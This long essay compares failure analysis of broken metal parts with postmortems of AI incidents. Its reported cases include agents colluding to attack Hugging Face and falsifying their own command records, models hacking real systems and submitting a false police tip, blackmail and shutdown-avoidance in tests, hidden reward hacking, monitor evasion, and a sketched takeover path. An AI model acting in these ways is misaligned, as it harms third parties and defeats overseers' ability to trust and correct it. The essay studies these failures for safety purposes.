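When a barrier around an AI system fails, investigators have to work out why from whatever evidence the system leaves behind. People who expect to learn from AI failures need that evidence to show the mechanism of failure. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it will, because nobody would know what the AI had been thinking. Metal is a fairly demanding comparison, since a broken part often carries a record of how it failed.

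### Reading a broken surface

*Fractography* is the study of broken surfaces to find out where a break began, how it spread and what caused it. An investigator usually starts with the naked eye or a magnifying glass. The smooth part of a fatigue break often has curved lines called *beach marks*, which look like the lines waves leave on sand. They form when the load changes or the machine stands idle, and each one shows where the edge of the crack was at that time. The lines curve around the *origin*, the place where the crack began, so an investigator can follow them back to it and look for a scratch, hole or flaw in the metal. A large rough area, where the last of the metal broke, suggests that the part was under a heavy load.

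An electron microscope may show much finer lines between the beach marks. These are *striations*, and under the right conditions each one marks how far the crack advanced in a single load cycle. Suppose the striations are 1 micrometre apart along a crack 5 mm long. The crack then took about

N = 5 mm / 0.001 mm = 5,000 cycles

to grow that far. If the part came from an aircraft cabin, the investigator can compare this figure with the number of flights in the logbook.

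The estimate is rough because striations usually get farther apart as a crack grows. If the spacing increases steadily from 0.2 to 1.8 micrometres, the average is still 1 micrometre, but the count is about 6,900 cycles, because the crack takes more cycles to grow through the finely spaced part. The count also leaves out the cycles before the crack formed. Some alloys hardly form striations, and the two faces of a crack can rub the marks away.

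When a crack grows less than about 0.1 micrometres per cycle, one striation may stand for many cycles. The structural steel crack in the earlier example, which grew from 1 mm to 25 mm, reaches that rate only when it is about 19 mm long. Reliable striations would therefore cover less than 4% of its 1.3 million cycles.

Fractography can leave large gaps. At Cockenzie, for example, investigators found where the crack began but not what started it. Rust and rubbing can spoil the marks on the broken metal, but nothing in the metal alters them to mislead the investigator.

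### What a failed model leaves behind

Someone investigating an AI system may have several kinds of evidence, if the developer has kept it and is willing to share it. Interpretability tools, listed last in the table, are methods for working out what the numbers inside a running network represent.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | What the agent read and did | Parts may be missing, or the agent may have altered them |
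| Written reasoning | The reasons the model gave as it worked | The real cause may not appear there |
| Weights | How the same model acts under changed conditions | A rerun may not match the original surroundings |
| Training data and records | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | There is far too much for people to read |
| Interpretability tools | Signs that the model's words do not match its internal state | The results are hard to interpret |

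Because a model's weights can be copied exactly, an AI developer can test an explanation on the same model that misbehaved, whereas a metallurgist has to break a different axle. The developer can restart a copy from any point in the transcript, change one sentence and see what the model does, then repeat this thousands of times.

Repeating a test matters because the same model can behave differently each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, someone who ran the exercise once would have a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and someone who ran it ten times would still have about a 10% chance.

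### Rerunning a failure

In September 2026, Anthropic published a study of four other incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In July the company had described three of these incidents and said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The models had repeatedly written this in their reasoning. By September Anthropic thought the models' statements had not justified such strong claims about their beliefs.

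The company had changed its mind largely because of experiments on the most serious case, which involved Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the computer outputs from the incident, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of them as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the signs that the systems were real, but something about the situation kept it from reaching that conclusion.

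The researchers then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to a harmful plan, with and without added signs that the systems were real. The signs raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside its limits in about 45% of reruns either way. If the belief in a simulation had been the main cause, weakening it should have changed what the model did.

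More direct warnings had a larger effect. When a line of output said outright that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of the exercise's limits worked best immediately before the model's next action:

| Steps the model took after the reminder | Reruns in which it stopped |
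|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. This is a good start on explaining the mechanism. Researchers can produce the effect on purpose and measure how quickly it returns, and a developer could respond by repeating the limits often. But each rerun began partway through a transcript that might already contain bad behaviour, and in longer reruns another model simulated the computer's replies. Nobody yet knows whether the figures would hold for a different task.

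A single transcript can also make a model look better than it is. In one run, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most reruns.

Together, interpretability tools gave only weak evidence that some of what Mythos 5 wrote did not match its internal state, or was more confident than that state justified. One tool produces written descriptions of the activity inside the network, but these can contain fabricated details. Another only scores single words. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and models' answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Yet Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told they were private, and in 13% otherwise. Its reasoning would also have misled one of the company's new automated monitors into treating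 the environment as simulated.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

Outside investigators had a harder job after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had given the agents exercises from a test of hacking ability, and an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's targets could not be broken into by the permitted method.

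Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. It did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards, which began in May, or their further break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

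The three investigators had planned to stay for two days. They received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. On a second visit they tried to trace a sample of messages to the agents that had written them, but most of those agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much fuller set for a third visit, which let the team match 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent, and 93 of them to the exact action.

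As with the Comet wreckage, recovering more evidence changed the findings. The team learned only on its third visit that agents had falsified records of their own commands. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, showed a command or result that differed from what the computer had done. The cases the team found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents' reasoning suggests they were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer rather than people.

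An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified records, and a more thorough falsification might leave nothing to find. METR argues that agents would probably have made intermediate attempts before they could falsify records that thoroughly, and that the team would have noticed those attempts. This is reasonable, but investigators shouldn't have to depend on it. Developers can help by keeping a second record where agents cannot reach it. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days from a separate record of the attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That check was also imperfect, because the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems too.

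The inquiry also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had first reported that its agents were trying to steal the test answers. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers reached by a forbidden method. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

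The difference affects the remedy, because a company that thought its agents were after the answers would guard the answers more closely, and that would not have stopped agents that already had them. But the evidence on motive is not very precise. An automated review of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak found that about 60 were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Most showed some interest in both, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully.

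The investigators used AI for most of the analysis because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Their main tool was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. It used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It also made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators saw no clear case of the model lying to them, but could not rule it out.

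The most serious limitation was that nobody could rerun the failure properly. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it removed the main advantage AI investigators have over metallurgists. METR could read the reasons the agents gave, but could not change a condition and see whether this model would still attack. METR's account of the agents' motives therefore relies heavily on written reasoning, the kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic in July.

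OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR accepted no payment. It stands by its findings, but admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected its judgement when drafting the report and negotiating redactions.

Redaction can leave readers with much less to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The investigators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust the investigators' judgement, whereas anyone with the Ariane 5 report could follow the argument from the faulty line of code to the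 loss of the rocket.

### Confusion or intent

Even a complete record of what an agent did may not show whether it knew it was causing harm. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, calls investigating such questions *model forensics*. It calls a harmful action *misalignment* if the system knew it was going against the user's intent, and a *mistake* if the system did not realise it was causing harm. Suppose a company catches a model deleting the code that monitors it. The model may have been trying to make a slow program run faster. If so, blocking deletions until a person approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the block, and the company will need stronger and more expensive defences.

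The essay lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have a milder explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. This looked like self-preservation, but the models stopped doing it once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. In another, researchers removed a prompt instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to pursue its goals, and blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% of runs to 18%. This case is less reassuring than the first because 18% is still a high rate.

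A small investigation of the model Kimi K2 Thinking shows how the method works. Researchers asked the model to add an automatic error check to some software and then save a file. The software already contained many errors, so the check stopped the model from saving. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work.

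The researchers tested explanations for this apparent laziness by checking what each one predicted. If the model was avoiding work, it should have cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have said, when asked about the same situation as an outsider, that the errors ought to stay. It never did. The researchers also let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model that knew it had done wrong might choose a narrower review after cheating, but this one didn't. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, though the model might have recognised the test or failed to understand it.

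This is close to how engineers test an explanation of a broken part, but it is hard to establish what a model "knew". Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of a real system when it saw that evidence alone, yet treated it as part of a simulation during the task. That is neither a simple mistake nor clear proof of intent. The essay warns that models may not have coherent, human-like motives, and that one part of a network may register something while another drives the behaviour.

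Investigators can sometimes avoid the question of what a model believed by testing what changes its behaviour. A reminder of the limits made Mythos 5 more likely to stop, whatever it believed. This does not always work, because a model that intends harm may obey every reminder while it thinks someone is watching. Such a model would also prefer to act when it could pass the harm off as a mistake. The essay predicts that model forensics will work on powerful AI, but not on superintelligence.

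Investigators also need to know how reliable their methods are. The essay suggests building two models that take the same harmful action, one deliberately and one by mistake, and checking whether the methods identify only the first as deliberate. Metallurgists do something similar when they break samples by known processes and compare the fracture surfaces with the one from an accident. The comparison is less certain for AI because a model built to misbehave may not resemble one that came to misbehave through ordinary training.

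### Looking for the cause in training

Reruns can show what sets off a behaviour without showing why the model has it. The Decoder describes METR's proposal for investigating both. Investigators would first find out which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They would then ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned changes would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

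The investigators would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also recommends removing parts of the training data to test their influence. OpenAI could look for the cause of GPT-4o's flattery in a similar way, by leaving out one change at a time.

Retraining models to find which tasks caused a behaviour could be expensive. With 20 suspect sets of tasks, a developer would have to train 20 models to remove each set once. If either of two sets is enough to produce the behaviour, removing only one won't stop it, and finding the pair could take up to 190 more models. A developer could save money by using small models or repeating only the last stage of training, but would then have to show that the result applied to the original model.

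The Hugging Face inquiry could not address this part of the proposal, because OpenAI's seven questions did not ask how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. Anthropic did search its training records, going back to the Claude 4 models, for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but found no definite root cause. Examples of such reasoning appeared during training but did not become more common over time, which suggests that the tasks did not directly reward it. Adding more tasks designed to teach good behaviour reduced the bias in a separate test, so this may be a useful remedy, but the result does not show where the bias came from.

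Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents independently. The first period is eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

The agreement helped even before September's study came out. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set in which models had internet access. The company found that set, along with the fourth incident, while collecting transcripts to give to METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

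## What postmortems of deployed AI have established since 2016

Anthropic never found a definite source in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Investigators of other AI failures have got further, and developers now follow some rules that came out of their work. Each case can be graded on whether somebody named a cause, reproduced the failure on purpose, predicted it in a new system, or turned the finding into a rule. A rule can come without the other three, as ASME's boiler code did.

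It also matters whether the fault was in the ordinary code around a model, which engineers can read and correct, or in what the model had learned.

### Tay, Uber and Cruise

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Users soon had it posting racist abuse, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's Peter Lee attributed the failure to a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability the company had overlooked, but he did not say what the vulnerability was. Microsoft's good experience with XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot already used by about 40 million people, had encouraged it to try something similar in the United States, but was a poor guide to what hostile users on Twitter would do.

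On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each switch, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road.

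With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified a collision ahead. A feature meant to stop the car braking at false alarms then delayed any response by a second. At 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs

d = v² / 2a = 19.2² / 14 ≈ 26 metres

to stop. At full speed it covers that distance in about 1.4 seconds, so the car was already slightly too late. But if it had braked hard at once, it would have hit her at roughly 15 mph instead of 39.

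The board named the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's safety culture. But the software fault was still well characterised. Uber changed the program to keep an object's history when its category changes and removed the one-second delay. It then ran the recorded data through the new version, which would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. An engineer can predict the same problem in any other car that discards an object's history this way. Uber didn't need to explain why the learned part of the system kept switching categories, because it could change the ordinary code that made the switching dangerous.

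In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but struck her. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after such a collision. The company estimated that the old software would have caused a similar accident once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so the expected number of such accidents was 0.05 to 0.5. More test driving was therefore unlikely to reveal the fault, but Cruise could have considered beforehand what the car would do with a person underneath it.

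### Faults outside the model

In August 2025 users complained that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced this to three separate faults in the systems that run the model. One fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests to one version of Claude at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another, a wrong server setting, made Thai or Chinese characters appear in English answers.

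The third fault took longest to understand. Claude writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token, and a fast approximate method was meant to pick the most probable ones. A compiler bug sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which other operations ran nearby and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. They eventually wrote a short program that reproduced it, and replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

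All this is ordinary software engineering, and it meets every grade for the code involved. Even so, Anthropic's tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The company traced the posts to an update that had been live for 16 hours in code separate from the model. The update had restored old instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. Staff reproduced the behaviour and found the lines responsible by removing instructions and testing the effect. Anyone can read those lines, but nobody could have predicted from them what Grok would post, because the model had learned its response to them in training.

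*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recounts a similar incident from May, when a change to Grok's instructions made it bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI then promised stricter review of such changes, but less than two months later another change caused a worse incident. Reviewers need to test what the model does with a new instruction, as well as confirm that the right people approved it.

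### Suspected causes in training

OpenAI could only partly explain GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said an update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Tests with a small group of users had gone well. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery that could have supported their concerns. OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it three days later.

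The general danger was already known. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites research from 2023 on how people may reward answers that agree with them over answers that are correct. A developer who had taken that research seriously could have predicted that giving users' ratings more weight would increase flattery, but not how much weight was too much. OpenAI published no results from retraining the model without the new reward, so its explanation is plausible but untested. Even so, the company made a rule, promising to test for flattery and to let such problems block a release.

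Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic blames the blackmail Claude models attempted in tests on internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The company also says its newer models no longer behave this way. The earlier experiment, in which removing one instruction made blackmail much rarer, identified a trigger, and Anthropic's explanation concerns why that trigger worked. The newer models' improvement is weak evidence for the explanation, since a remedy can work even if the diagnosis is wrong, as may have happened with the riveted seams of boilers.

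### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

One finding about learned behaviour meets all four grades. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI led by Bowen Baker found that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning detected far more cheating than one with access only to its actions and outputs. To reduce the cheating, they tried penalising the model whenever it wrote about cheating, but it could learn to hide its intentions and continue.

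Google later repeated the experiment by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any product. Most of the detail is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

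| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model cheated 100 times in a sample taken at the start and failed to mention it 11 times. If cheating rose in proportion to its signs, a sample of the same size at the end would contain 126 cases of cheating, 46 of them unmentioned. A monitor that relied on the model's reasoning would miss about four times as many cases. Someone who only counted suspicious words would think cheating had fallen by more than half.

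Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In that run the model kept mentioning its cheating at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably caused the difference. Google published this result about 19 months after OpenAI's researchers had described the effect, showing that it held for another company's model. It follows that developers shouldn't penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning.

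Developers still have to enforce the rule against training on models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a fraction of the company's training runs had accidentally broken it too, although the company works hard to avoid this. Anthropic traced the errors to several misconfigurations. In April 2026 it stopped changing its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system with technical barriers to prevent them. The rule was well known by then, and the companies broke it through ordinary software faults.

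The rule also doesn't cover every way a model can come to hide its cheating. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Black and colleagues (2026) trained models with a penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour, a common technique that isn't aimed at the content of the reasoning. The models learned to cheat while writing as though they were solving the problem honestly. This is the same failure, apparently produced by a different mechanism, so a developer who follows the rule should still check whether the reasoning matches the actions.

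### "Persistence" and the police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts its cases into four groups: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic considered the cases much less severe than its earlier hacking incidents and said they had minimal effect.

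Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page gave none. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. Anthropic noticed on 28 September. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until the company told them, and found that their website had marked it as spam.

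In another case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool hosted by a university. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, and used it to copy the script's own code. It then found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server.

Anthropic calls most of these actions "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The term describes a failure mode but does not explain why Claude carries on. It also fits the police tip badly, since nothing was blocking Claude there. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content in that case and was not trying to mislead anyone.

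The description still suggests when to expect trouble. Many of the exercises in the Hugging Face incident had no permitted solution, and the university's tool was unavailable. To test whether such obstacles lead agents to break rules, developers could take tasks that an agent completes honestly, block the permitted route and count how often it breaks a rule. Anthropic already asks outside testers to confirm that every exercise can be solved. It also tells them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a false statement about the test environment may lead a model to treat its observations as unreliable. Testers can apply these design rules, which were drawn from accidents, before anyone has explained persistence.

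Anthropic has built blocking tools that stopped all of the October cases in tests. This check is necessary but weak, because the engineers already knew the cases. The company has also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works.

### Producing misalignment on purpose

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to reproduce a wider failure from a suspected cause. The researchers took a pretrained model, taught it about ways to cheat, and trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic knew could be cheated. One way to cheat was to make a program exit early with a signal that the tests had passed.

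The model learned to cheat, and its scores on six tests of other misbehaviour began to rise at about the point where cheating succeeded in more than 2% of attempts. According to a list quoted by CyberScoop, the behaviour the researchers saw included sabotaging safety research, cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues. In 12% of runs of one test, the model tried to sabotage code meant to detect reward hacking. When the researchers penalised cheating in a comparison run on the same tasks, the other misbehaviour did not increase.

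To test why cheating has this effect, the researchers told the model in some runs that cheating was acceptable. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment*, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, so cheating alone can't account for the effect. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to be the sort of system that misbehaves when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it has permission.

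This experiment is impressive because it changed the supposed mechanism and left the cheating in place. Other researchers have had less success in reproducing the wider misalignment. Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used four openly available models from two families, with 7 billion to 120 billion weights. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, all the models learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment appeared only on some tests, such as framing a colleague, and not reliably across models or runs. OpenAI found no misaligned behaviour when it ran some of the same tests on one of its own models, but this was a weak test of the theory because the model seldom succeeded in cheating during training.

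Cheating is easy to reproduce. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers gave the small model Qwen3-4B programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the function that checked its answers. Without being told to cheat, the model discovered the loophole in every run within about 80 to 100 training steps, and afterwards cheated 79% of the time.

In August 2026 Anthropic described a larger experiment in which it trained a powerful model on 80 of its own environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward, evaded monitors and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

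The comparison is good evidence that faulty tasks can cause serious misbehaviour, but it is less clear that they caused the real incidents. All 80 environments were open to cheating, whereas in April Anthropic had flagged just over 10% of its usual mix for problems of any kind, including broken tasks. The same doubt applies to accelerated tests of metal. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to its incidents, but does not think they were the only cause. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms.

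### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some failures may come from what an agent sees while it works, as well as from its training. For example, OpenAI's agents used DSEwiki to share ways around their restrictions, although this does not show how many of the agents that read the posts would have broken the rules anyway.

If agents do copy each other, the layout of their network could strongly affect whether cheating spreads. Suppose 40% of the agents that see another agent cheat copy it. If four agents can see each cheater, each cheat leads to 4 × 0.4, or 1.6, more on average, and cheating spreads. With only two observers, the average falls to 0.8, and the cheating tends to die out. A developer could measure the real percentage by experiment and limit how many other agents each one can observe.

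### Predicting the next model's failures

The table grades each case by the evidence described above. "Predicted" means people could expect the failure in a system before it occurred there.

| Case | Cause named | Reproduced | Predicted | Rule or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Only vaguely | No | No | Withdrawn |
| Uber, 2018 | Yes | Yes, from recorded data | Yes, in similar software | Keep the object's history |
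| Cruise, 2023 | Yes | Not clearly | Yes, in similar software | Stay put after a collision |
| Anthropic's three faults, 2025 | Yes | Yes, for the compiler bug | Yes, in the same code | Exact calculation and new tests |
| Grok, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Remove the instructions |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Suspected | No published result | Only in general terms | Test for flattery before release |
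| Claude's blackmail in tests | Suspected | The trigger only | No | Changes to training |
| Penalised reasoning, 2025–26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Don't penalise the reasoning |
| Claude's persistence, 2026 | No, only described | In part | Only in general terms | Blocking tools, no live internet |
| Misalignment from reward hacking | Yes | Yes, but not reliably elsewhere | Not reliably | Remove loopholes or permit the cheating |

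Faults in surrounding software do well on all four criteria, for the same reasons as Ariane 5. Several learned behaviours have a named trigger and a remedy, but only the effect of penalising reasoning clearly qualifies as a characterised mechanism. Even there, the prediction is only that hidden cheating will increase, not by how much.

Knowing about a failure mode in advance has not been enough to predict how serious it will become. Anthropic had described biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models before the hacking incidents. Claude Fable 5, for example, had made excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of anything as severe as Mythos 5's attack. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the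 exercise's limits.

Anthropic has since built such an exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. This is an improvement on a known failure, but the newer models always said first that their surroundings were simulated. They were right in this test, so the 30% may be a poor estimate of what they would do on a real network.

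Abilities that matter for safety don't always rise steadily from one model to the next. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for that ability did not exist yet.

Developers also disagree about which stage of training to watch. Anthropic has found that defects in reinforcement learning contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers expected something similar, but found that most of Gemini's safety-related traits seemed to come from its initial training and a later stage of learning from example answers. They warned that this might not apply to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini. Both findings could be correct, in which case a lesson from one company's postmortem may not help another.

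A quantitative theory of training would help most. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper reports that the framework held up across several training set-ups.

A much simpler model with made-up figures shows why such measurements matter. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of cheating, meaning the ratio of dishonest runs to honest ones, by 1.05. A model that starts by cheating in 1% of runs will cheat in half of them after

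ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 steps

A model that starts out cheating in one run in a million needs about 283 steps. A developer who examined 1,000 runs at the start would almost certainly see no cheating, but three times as much training would make it just as common. To forecast how common cheating will become, the developer would have to know both the starting rate and the multiplier, and either could change with the next model.

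Researchers could test such a forecast as ReliaWiki's testers did with paper clips. They would fit the formula to existing models and publish the expected rate before training the next one. If the forecast held across several generations of models, it would be better evidence of a mechanism than any explanation written after the failure.

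## Whether lessons from weaker AI arrive in time and still apply

A forecast of cheating that held across several generations of models would also help settle how much people can learn before a first critical try, which Marks and Yudkowsky disagree about. The answer depends on four conditions, all of which must hold. People must survive enough failures to learn from them. The mechanisms behind those failures must persist in stronger systems. Researchers must explain the mechanisms before newer models make the explanations obsolete, and developers and governments must act on the results. Nineteenth-century boiler owners had plenty of explosions to learn from and a fair idea of the main causes, but thousands of people still died because few owners or legislators acted.

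### A queue of unexplained failures

Little's law, a result from the study of queues, shows how the number of new failures and the speed of research combine. In a queue that is neither growing nor shrinking, the average number waiting is

L = λW

where λ is the number that arrive each year and W is the average wait in years. Suppose a failure mechanism joins the queue when it first appears in an AI system and leaves when somebody has characterised it. If 4 appear each year and each takes six months to characterise, then 4 × 0.5, or 2, are unexplained at any time. If each takes five years, 20 are.

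Both inputs are assumptions, since nobody has measured them. But the difference between 2 and 20 unexplained mechanisms could matter a great deal. If each mechanism had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster people could not recover from, the yearly risk would be about 2% with 2 mechanisms and 18% with 20.

The two sides dispute different inputs. Christiano expects each model to be a small step from the last, which would keep λ low. Marks hopes weaker AIs will do safety research, which would shorten W. People who expect AI to speed up its own development think λ will rise. Yudkowsky could accept any of these estimates, because he thinks the failure that matters most will first appear in a system that can already kill everyone, so nobody would get to study it.

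The law also applies only while researchers characterise mechanisms as fast as they appear. If 5 mechanisms appear each year and researchers can characterise only 4, the backlog grows by one every year and the wait gets longer.

### Will there be more clear warnings?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, thought it was far more severe than any previous public misalignment incident. She wrote that six months earlier, a typical reward hack involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on ways to defeat a scorer and hide what they had done, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. She felt that this was more than halfway from the earlier hacks to a full AI takeover.

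In the takeover she has in mind, agents inside an AI company secretly keep themselves running on its computers, weaken the monitoring, draw in newer models and eventually control how the company develops AI. In late August she expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. She also suspected that July's warning might be the last clear one, because the agents in that case had been trying to fool an automatic scorer, and agents that tried to fool people could hide much better.

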